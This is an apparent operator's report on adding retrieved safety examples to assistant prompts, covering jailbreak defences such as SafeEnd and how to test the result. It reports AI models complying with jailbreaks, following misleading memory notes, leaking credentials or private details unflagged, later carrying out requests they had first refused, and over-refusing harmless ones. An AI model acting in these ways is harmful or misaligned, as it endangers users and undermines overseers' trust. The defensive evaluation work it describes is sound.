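|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking mode | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

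Qwen 7B Chat had the worst result. Its safety rate fell from 96.5% to 75.3% when three harmless questions and answers followed the task prompt. With no system prompt or examples, the rate was 79.0%, so adding the examples made the model slightly less safe than it was with neither.

The case for combining examples with role prompts is weaker than the reported average suggests. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary examples add an average of 2.0 points when thinking mode is left out, but the four values in their table average 1.4. Their averages for task prompts include thinking mode. If the averages for role prompts also include it, the gain from ordinary examples falls to 0.1 points and the gain from refusals becomes a loss of 0.9.

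Across all four datasets, adding ordinary examples to role prompts lowered safety by an average of 0.6 points, and adding refusals lowered it by 0.9. With task prompts, the average losses were 3.0 and 4.0 points. The results varied too much between models and datasets to predict the effect on a particular model from these averages.

In thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, Qwen3 8B became less safe in all four combinations. Refusals reduced its safety much more than ordinary examples did, which is a concern for anyone planning to fill a collection with refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning is another point where a harmful request can lead the model to comply. We can't tell from one small model whether larger reasoning models have the same weakness, but an operator who uses one should test for it.

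As mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues think that examples reinforce a role but distract from a task. They give a formula for each mechanism. For role prompts, they use Bayesian updating. If θ is a way of behaving, and the k examples have requests x₁ to xₖ and replies y₁ to yₖ, then:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

Safe replies are more likely if the role θ is "behave like a safe assistant", so each safe reply should strengthen that role. For task prompts, the instruction's share of attention is roughly proportional to L₀ / (L₀ + L₁), where L₀ is the number of tokens in the instruction and L₁ is the number in the examples. A 40-token instruction followed by 120 tokens of examples would make up a quarter of the text.

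Their own table contradicts several of the predictions:

- Examples should always help role prompts, but refusals lowered Qwen3 8B's safety by 1.9 points even without thinking mode.
- Examples should always hurt task prompts, but ordinary examples raised Qwen3 8B's safety by 4.7 points.
- Longer examples should do more damage to task prompts. The researchers say the refusals were longer, but the ordinary examples hurt Llama 2 and Qwen 7B Chat more. In the one example of each kind that they print, the ordinary one is also slightly longer.

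A deeper problem is that both mechanisms should apply to both prompts. Safe replies are evidence of safe behaviour whatever the system prompt, and extra text competes with a role description as much as with a task. The two prompts that Wang and colleagues tested are also similar. Both come before the examples, are about the same length and tell the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't confirmed the mechanisms by looking inside the models.

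An operator shouldn't choose a role prompt based on this theory. Testing the actual system prompt with and without retrieved examples would be safer. If competition for attention is part of the problem, repeating the main instruction after the examples might help, as the last line of the household assistant's prompt does, but the study didn't try this.

### Following a stored case that doesn't fit

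The kettle example fails because its advice conflicts with a fact in the new request. The closest evidence on this kind of failure comes from agents that retrieve notes from past tasks.

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents notes that were plausible but wrong for the task. Each note had a "do" part and a "don't" part, much like the lessons from a contrastive pair. For a task that required adding a product review, the helpful note was to start from the product page, and the conflicting note was to use the account dashboard and avoid the product page.

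On 77 tasks where memory had been known to affect the outcome, agents followed the conflicting note at the first step 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then built 231 longer tasks, each with a tempting wrong route, so that they didn't have to select tasks by outcome. The agents saw the same note at every step:

| Model | Success with no note | With helpful note | With conflicting note | With note from another task |
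|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.8% | 36.3% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.5% | 53.2% | 1.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | 62.3% | 6.9% | 31.2% |

Irrelevant notes had little effect, but relevant notes that were wrong almost eliminated success. All four models lost at least 79% of their original success rate. Chen and colleagues emphasise that stronger agents lost more, which is true in percentage points, but mainly because those agents started with higher success rates. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, lost the smallest share of its original rate.

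A stricter search may not fix this. On 684 tasks, retrieving notes that the system had generated automatically changed success by −1.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and +1.7 for the larger one. Using only notes that passed a relevance check changed it by −2.3 and −1.7 points. In a comparison of formats, notes with "do" and "don't" parts had larger effects than plain reflections, both helpful and harmful. A contrastive format might likewise make a wrong entry in a safety collection more damaging.

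Moving the conflicting note from the system prompt to the end of each page description changed the harm by no more than half a point. Adding a warning to verify the note before acting on it worked better. For Qwen3.5 27B, the warning reduced the harm from conflicting notes by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful notes by 11.0 points. The agent seems to have become less willing to follow any note, without getting much better at telling helpful notes from conflicting ones.

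A more selective approach was to let the agent try without a note and give it a helpful note only if it failed. On the longer tasks, this did about as well as always providing the note, and on the 77 tasks it raised the larger Qwen model's success rate from 41.6% to 50.6%. A household assistant could similarly retrieve examples only if a checker finds a problem in its draft. But failures could be detected in the experiment, whereas a safety checker may miss a dangerous draft.

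These tests measured whether agents completed web tasks when given notes that the researchers wrote to be misleading. A reviewed collection should contain far fewer wrong entries, so the success rates don't apply to it. But a model using such a collection could well show the same tendency to follow a stored case over the facts of the current task. Even a correct entry, like the one about the kettle, can be wrong for a new request.

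### Problems that grow with the memory

Notes can cause harm even when nobody designs them to mislead. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested office assistants that store ordinary emails, memos and records. They froze the memory at different sizes and sent the same 40 requests at each size.

They ran each request with and without the memory. They counted a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the system had retrieved. This excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The automatic judge agreed with human labels about 91% of the time.

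Violations generally became more common as the memory grew. In simulated records from a medical practice and a university, systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that kept mostly recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the stored interactions didn't remove the increase, so the memory's content mattered more than its order. These rates don't show how common the problem is in practice, because the tests used requests that had already caused a violation in at least one memory system. With randomly chosen requests, violations were less common but still increased as the memory grew.

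Some assistants revealed one person's information to another or used an old address after someone had corrected it. Others combined details that should have been kept separate. In one case, the memory held two authorised severance payments, of £15,000 and £25,000, which the system had summarised as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, an amount nobody had approved.

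A curated collection can have similar faults. An entry copied from the logs may contain a customer's address or medical history, which a reviewer should remove before storing the entry. A lesson drawn from several cases should state the conditions under which each case applied. Summarizing the kettle case as "vinegar removes limescale" omits those conditions and is more dangerous than the original.

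Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work on a software developer's computer. They gave each agent 20 routine jobs and up to 20,000 tokens of notes about unrelated work, then checked whether it exposed passwords or other credentials. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed credentials more often as the notes grew longer, and no agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. The researchers suggest that the extra text distracts the agent from its safety instructions and makes handling credentials look routine.

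This seems to conflict with *The Compliance Trap*, where irrelevant notes had little effect. Those notes were only about 100 words long, so the amount of text could explain the difference. Four short examples about cleaning may therefore do little harm even if dozens of long ones would make the answer worse, although neither study tested that range.

### Changing how the examples appear

The best-tested change is to put a safe example at the end of the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeEnd, which adds one example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's request. The example is the same for every user.

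Across four kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmful requests, SafeEnd reduced average attack success from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B. A defence that inserted ten refusals, based on the fixed examples of Wei and colleagues, only reduced the Llama figure to 66.5%. Position made most of the difference. These are average success rates for Llama on two of the attacks:

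| Position of the safe example | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No safe example | 75.4% |
| Start of the prompt | 69.7% |
| Middle of the prompt | 53.1% |
| After the user's request | 2.2% |

Wrongful refusals hardly changed on XSTest, rising from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen. On OKTest, another set of harmless requests, Qwen's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. The example added about 0.05 seconds to each answer. SafeEnd also stopped every attempt at two kinds of jailbreak on all four models in the main test, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a perfect result like this needs independent replication.

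The theory behind SafeEnd doesn't explain the effect of position. Chen and colleagues treat each example as a small temporary training step that shifts the model's internal representation of the request:

total shift ≈ shift from the harmful context + shift from the safe example

Addition gives the same result in any order, so the formula can't explain why the example works at the end but barely works at the start. These models process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can't change how they have already represented that request. It can still influence the answer that follows, and recent text may carry more weight.

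SafeEnd doesn't test contrastive pairs, and nobody has shown that a retrieved pair works better after the user's question than before it. An operator would also need to mark the example clearly, so that the model answers the user instead of the sample request. In the bleached sink example, a fixed refusal at the end might discourage the model from giving useful advice.

Another option is to describe the unsafe reply instead of quoting it. The toilet-cleaner entry could say, "The assistant recommended a second chemical that reacts with bleach to give off toxic vapour." The model has no dangerous instruction to copy word for word, but it isn't told that the chemical was ammonia. Two studies support this approach indirectly. Zhao and Yu improved accuracy with past mistakes without showing a bad reply in full, and agents using ReasoningBank did slightly better when given written lessons from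 failures. Neither study compared descriptions with quotations or measured safety.

An operator who does quote the reply can label it on both sides, with "UNSAFE REPLY, do not follow" before it and "END OF UNSAFE REPLY" after it. The second label shows where the bad advice stops. It adds only a few tokens, and if software cuts off one label, the other remains. None of the studies described here compares one label with two, so this suggestion is based on common sense.

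The simplest change is to drop the unsafe examples. The dialogue-safety study and Safety Context Retrieval both achieved large safety gains with safe replies alone, so there is more evidence for this approach than for contrastive pairs. It loses any benefit of showing the mistake, but it is probably still better for a model that sometimes copies labelled mistakes.

Dropping unsafe examples wouldn't fix the answer about the sink, because the kettle example is a safe one. Instead, the operator should add a limit to the reason given in that example: "Vinegar is suitable here because the kettle contains no bleach. Never use it on a surface that someone has just bleached." The model can then check whether the new request meets that condition.

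## Testing the system and deciding whether to use it

Adding a limit to the kettle example might stop the dangerous advice about the sink, but it might also make the assistant less likely to recommend vinegar for anything. To find out, an operator has to send the same requests with and without the change and compare the replies. The operator also has to test the whole system this way.

### Seven versions to compare

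The test should use the same model, system prompt and requests throughout, and change only the examples:

| Version | Compare it with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | How well the model does already |
| Fixed pair, chosen by a reviewer | No examples | Whether examples help without a search |
| Random pair | No examples | Whether the labels, format and extra text change the replies |
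| Nearest safe example only | No examples | Whether one relevant good reply is enough |
| Nearest unsafe example only | No examples | Whether the model heeds the warning or copies the mistake |
| Nearest pair | Fixed pair, random pair, nearest safe example | Whether the search, the similarity and the unsafe example are each worth having |
| Nearest pair with reasoning | Nearest pair | Whether longer reasons justify their length |

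A pair contains two examples and the single safe version contains only one, so adding an eighth version with the two nearest safe examples would make that comparison fairer. ATHENA tested five of the seven versions. It didn't test a fixed pair, and all its examples included an evaluator's feedback, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of including reasons.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) used a design like this in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't, and with random harmless documents. The models answered 6% to 26% of the questions correctly without documents, 41% to 91% with documents that included the answer, and at most 3.2% with random documents.

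Relevant documents had little effect on most models' safety, but they made Qwen 2.5 7B less safe. When it was asked how to disperse a chemical agent, its answer began with a statement that the documents lacked the information but still listed steps. Qwen fell from third safest of the five models without documents to least safe with relevant ones, so an operator can't rely on a safety score measured without retrieval.

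The random documents also made some refusals misleading. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one harmful question because the request was dangerous, but with random documents it declined because they were about gardening. A random pair of safety examples could have a similar effect, so reviewers should record why the model declined.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what an operator needs to know:

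- Unsafe replies: the share of replies that reviewers judge harmful, counted separately for harmful and harmless requests.
- Wrongful refusals: the share of requests the model should have answered but declined.
- Helpfulness: how well each reply meets the user's legitimate need, including whether a refusal offers an alternative.
- Relevance: the share of retrieved examples that reviewers think bear on the request.
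- Added tokens and delay: the extra text per request, and the extra waiting time for a typical user and for the slowest 5%.

A refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how well recent models told dangerous biology requests from legitimate ones. It scored them using Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on requests the model should decline minus the rate on requests it should answer. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J near zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J.

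A model's rate of unsafe replies doesn't always predict its rate of wrongful refusals. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two across 72 models, although among the safest model families, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), no model kept both harmful compliance below 15% and wrongful refusals below 2%.

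Helpfulness also needs its own score. When Sadhu and colleagues added their critic to GPT-3.5-Turbo without examples, the model's safety rate rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but its helpfulness fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

The test should include disguised requests and longer conversations. In Wang and colleagues' study of system prompts, Qwen3 8B in thinking mode replied safely to 97.3% of plain harmful requests, but only 52.0% when jailbreaks disguised them. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that first refused a dangerous request later carried it out. The share was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Mistral Large 3, a difference that a test of single replies would miss.

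### Keeping the test separate from the collection

Suppose the test includes "My toilet cleaner is too weak, so what can I mix with the bleach?" The collection already has almost the same question, with a reviewer's explanation of the right answer. A good reply would show that the model can use an answer it is given, but not that it can handle a new question.

During the test, the operator should remove near-copies of test requests from the collection, along with entries from the same original conversations. Embeddings can find reworded copies, and word matching can find shared templates. A person has to check the matches, because deleting everything above a similarity threshold would also delete the look-alike requests, which are the hardest and most useful cases. The operator can also build the collection from logs up to a certain date and test on requests that arrived later.

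Near-copies are still useful for separately testing whether the system has fixed known failures. Safety Context Retrieval's tests of new attack patterns were closer to this kind of test, because the stored and test requests followed the same patterns.

The operator should also split the results by how similar each request is to its nearest stored entry. If half the requests in a test have a close match, examples might raise safe replies from 58% to 78% for that half and do nothing for the rest, which would raise the overall figure from 58% to 68%. If only a tenth of real requests have a close match, the gain in practice would be about two points. Each request should be in the same group for every version of the system, including the one without examples.

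Chen and colleagues found that the number of relevant entries also matters, so a topic with only two entries may do badly for that reason alone.

### Checking the automatic judge

A language model can score thousands of replies cheaply, but its scores need checking against people's. Percentage agreement isn't enough, because if 95 of 100 replies are safe, a judge that calls them all safe agrees with people 95% of the time but misses every unsafe reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, a judge agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

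In a better check, reviewers label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample includes extra unsafe replies so that there are enough to count. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) did this with 185 replies but only one human reviewer, and found a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe replies.

Judges can also miss some kinds of unsafe replies. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three judges rate the same replies about fraud, one flagged 0.2% as unsafe and another flagged 16.2%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. An accountant would therefore need to check a sample of the bookkeeping assistant's replies.

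Helpfulness may be harder to judge than safety. In ATHENA, agreement between the judge and people, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness. People agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.76 and 0.44. A checklist for each request, such as "names ammonia and acids, and says what to use instead", would probably make helpfulness easier to judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a judge's score:

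corrected safe rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of replies the judge classifies as safe, q₁ is the share of truly safe replies it classifies as safe, and q₀ is the share of truly unsafe replies it classifies as unsafe. Human labels provide estimates of q₀ and q₁. Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If the true safe rate is 58% without examples and 68% with them, the judge's classifications will give rates of about 64.8% and 70.8%, so a 10-point gain will appear to be 6 points. The formula recovers the true rates. For the replies with examples, it gives (0.708 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.68.

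The human labels limit how precise the correction can be. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe labelled replies, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of roughly 8 percentage points either side of the 68%, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other replies.

The judge's error rate may also differ between versions. Suppose 60% of replies are truly safe both with and without examples, and the judge accepts 95% of the safe ones each time. Without examples, it misses 20% of the unsafe replies. With examples, the unsafe replies sound more careful, and it misses 40%. The measured safe rate will then rise from 65% to 73%, even though the true rate is the same.

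Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind when comparing two models on test questions. On biology questions, both judges assessed one model's answers much less accurately than the other's. Applying the same correction to both models could therefore lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. For the same reason, an operator should have people label replies from every version. In a test with a few hundred requests, it may be simplest for people to label every reply from the two most important versions.

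### How many requests the test needs

For two separate groups, the approximate number of requests in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise in safe replies from 58% to 68%, n is 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2176) / 0.01, or about 360. This is 12 times the size of ATHENA's test set.

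Detecting smaller differences takes many more requests. A rise from 62% to 68%, the gap ATHENA reported between using one safe example and using a pair, takes about 990 requests per group to detect. An imperfect judge also increases the number needed. With the judge described above, the 10-point gain shows up as six points and takes about 950 requests per group to detect.

Testing the system with and without examples on the same requests usually reduces the number of requests needed. If examples change 15% of replies from unsafe to safe and 5% from safe to unsafe, the net gain is 10 percentage points, and a paired test needs only about 155 requests to detect it. A pilot can estimate how many replies change. Running each request five times gives a steadier result for that request, but the test still covers only 155 different requests, not 775.

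Seven versions allow 21 comparisons, so on average about one would look significant at the 5% level even if all seven worked equally well. The operator should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing any results. For most operators, that is the comparison between the nearest pair and a fixed pair, because a fixed pair costs much less to run.

### Weighing harm prevented against help refused

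Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Retrieved examples cut unsafe replies to the harmful ones from 30% to 10%, and raise wrongful refusals of the other 980 from 2% to 4%:

| Outcome | Without examples | With examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to 20 harmful requests | 6 | 2 | 4 fewer |
| Wrongful refusals of 980 harmless requests | 19.6 | 39.2 | About 20 more |

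The system wrongly refuses about five more people for each unsafe reply it prevents. A test with 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests would have shown 100 fewer unsafe replies and 10 more wrongful refusals. Balanced test sets are useful for measuring rates, but the operator has to apply them to its real mix of requests.

Adding the examples is worthwhile if an average unsafe reply does more than about five times as much harm as an average wrongful refusal. If the unsafe replies would help someone poison a neighbour, preventing one justifies annoying five users. If they are mostly rude jokes, the operator should probably leave the examples out. When only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the examples cause about 100 wrongful refusals for each unsafe reply they prevent, which only the prevention of severe harm could justify.

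Averages can also hide how serious the errors are. The four replies the system prevented might all have been minor, while the two that remain might be dangerous. A wrongful refusal can be serious too, for example when someone has just breathed in fumes and asks what to do. It makes sense to count severe cases separately and read every one.

The calculation also leaves out harmless questions that get dangerous answers, like the toilet-cleaner question. If the retrieved examples cut such answers from 1% to 0.5% of the 980 harmless requests, they prevent about five more unsafe replies, and the ratio falls to roughly two refusals per unsafe reply prevented. For a household assistant, preventing these answers may be most of the benefit.

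### A comparison of methods that need no training

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and tested eight methods under the same conditions. Some methods change the prompt, others the model's internal activity, and others how it picks each token. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

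The method closest to this report's subject is Goal Prioritization. It adds a short policy, two fixed examples and an instruction to check safety before answering. One example gives a helpful answer to a harmless question and the other refuses a harmful one. Both answers are safe, so the examples aren't a contrastive pair, and the method doesn't retrieve them by searching. The study also can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the policy and the safety check.

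These are some of the results for Mistral. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a request, and AutoDAN generates more natural-looking attacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and another model scored the replies to the Alpaca instructions out of 10.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | GCG attacks that succeeded | AutoDAN attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused | MMLU | Alpaca |
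|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 9% | 55.6% | 8.4 |
| Safety system prompt | 90.0% | 10.0% | 61.0% | 23% | 52.1% | 8.1 |
| Goal Prioritization | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 38% | 32.8% | 9.3 |
| Intention Analysis (model states the user's aim first) | 99.0% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 36% | 30.1% | 6.6 |
| SAGE (model judges safety first) | 100.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 100% | 26.1% | 9.6 |
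| CAA (shifts internal activity towards refusal) | 75.0% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 19% | 55.6% | 7.0 |
| ROSE (avoids tokens that a bad prompt favours) | 82.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% | 12% | 52.4% | 7.4 |

Goal Prioritization gave the best protection against both attacks, but it made Mistral refuse four times as many harmless requests. On Llama 2, it raised wrongful refusals from 40% to 82%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the refusal rate for plain harmful requests to 94.0%, compared with 97.5% for the system prompt. But it cut AutoDAN's success rate from 71.0% to 3.0%, while the system prompt cut it only to 52.5%.

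The refusal scores may be too high. Si and colleagues counted a harmful request as refused if the reply contained a phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "harmful" and "I must", so a reply that warned the user and then gave full instructions could count as a refusal. If they used the same list for XSTest, a good answer that began with a safety judgment could also count as a refusal, which might explain SAGE's score of 100%. Each of these tests also used only 200 prompts.

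The drop in MMLU may overstate the loss of usefulness. Goal Prioritization lowered Llama 3.1 70B's MMLU score from 63.8% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but its Alpaca score rose from 8.9 to 9.6. The model probably still had the knowledge. Si and colleagues suspect that the added text disturbs its understanding of the task. It may also have stopped answering in the expected format, which would still be a serious fault in a product that relies on a fixed one.

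Goal Prioritization added about 770 tokens to each Mistral prompt but less than half a second to the average reply time, which was 9.3 seconds. On Llama 2, it slightly reduced the reply time because the replies were shorter. ROSE roughly doubled the reply time on both models. A retrieval system would need time to search for examples as well as to process the longer prompt.

The study tested only old models, all but one of them small. *BLINDSPOT* and *RefusalBench* include models released in 2026, but they measure the models' own refusals rather than the effect of retrieved examples. Sending harmful questions to current models can break the provider's terms, which is why Indira Saravanan and Fraser used only open models. With newer models, retrieved examples may have fewer mistakes to fix but still cause extra refusals, so an operator should repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

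### Choosing between methods

| Method | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Retrieved examples | Failures cover many topics, change often and depend on details a reviewer can explain. Someone can maintain the collection. |
| Fixed prompt | A few rules or examples cover most failures, or delay and cost matter more than the remaining ones. |
| Filter | The right response is to block, and a single failure could do serious harm. |
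| Fine-tuning | The policy is stable, the operator can train the model and has plenty of good replies, and heavy traffic makes long prompts expensive. |

It makes sense to start with a fixed prompt and add retrieval only if that clearly improves the results. The choice can also depend on access, because people who use a model only through a provider's interface usually can't change its internal activity or token choices. Where training is possible, retrieval may still work at least as well, since it beat fine-tuning in the dialogue-safety study.

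Where a mistake could kill someone, examples shouldn't be the only protection. A filter on the finished reply can catch errors that the examples don't prevent. The operator should test the two together. When Si and colleagues combined Goal Prioritization with two other methods on Llama 2, the GCG attack's success rate fell from 39.5% to 4.0%, but the model's conversation score fell from 7.0 to 4.7 out of 10.

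### When to change or withdraw the system

A system can pass its test and get worse later, as users, products and the underlying model change. To keep checking it, the operator can generate a second reply without examples for a small random share of requests, hide that reply from the user, and have reviewers compare the two. These signs call for a change:

- Wrongful refusals rise only in the replies with examples.
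- Similarity scores fall, or reviewers find more of the retrieved examples irrelevant.
- The same few entries appear in prompts on unrelated topics.
- Replies repeat wording or advice from stored unsafe examples.
- The provider updates the model, which calls for a repeat of the original test.

Testing a sample of replies can miss rare failures. If reviewers read 300 replies and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe replies could still be about 1%.

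Problems that justify switching the examples off immediately include a dangerous reply that clearly came from a stored example, a private detail leaking from the collection, and evidence of tampering with the collection. The operator should also withdraw the system if the hidden comparison shows no benefit over a fixed prompt, since retrieving examples makes users wait longer. The replacement needs testing before launch too, because removing the examples may bring back the failures they were meant to prevent.
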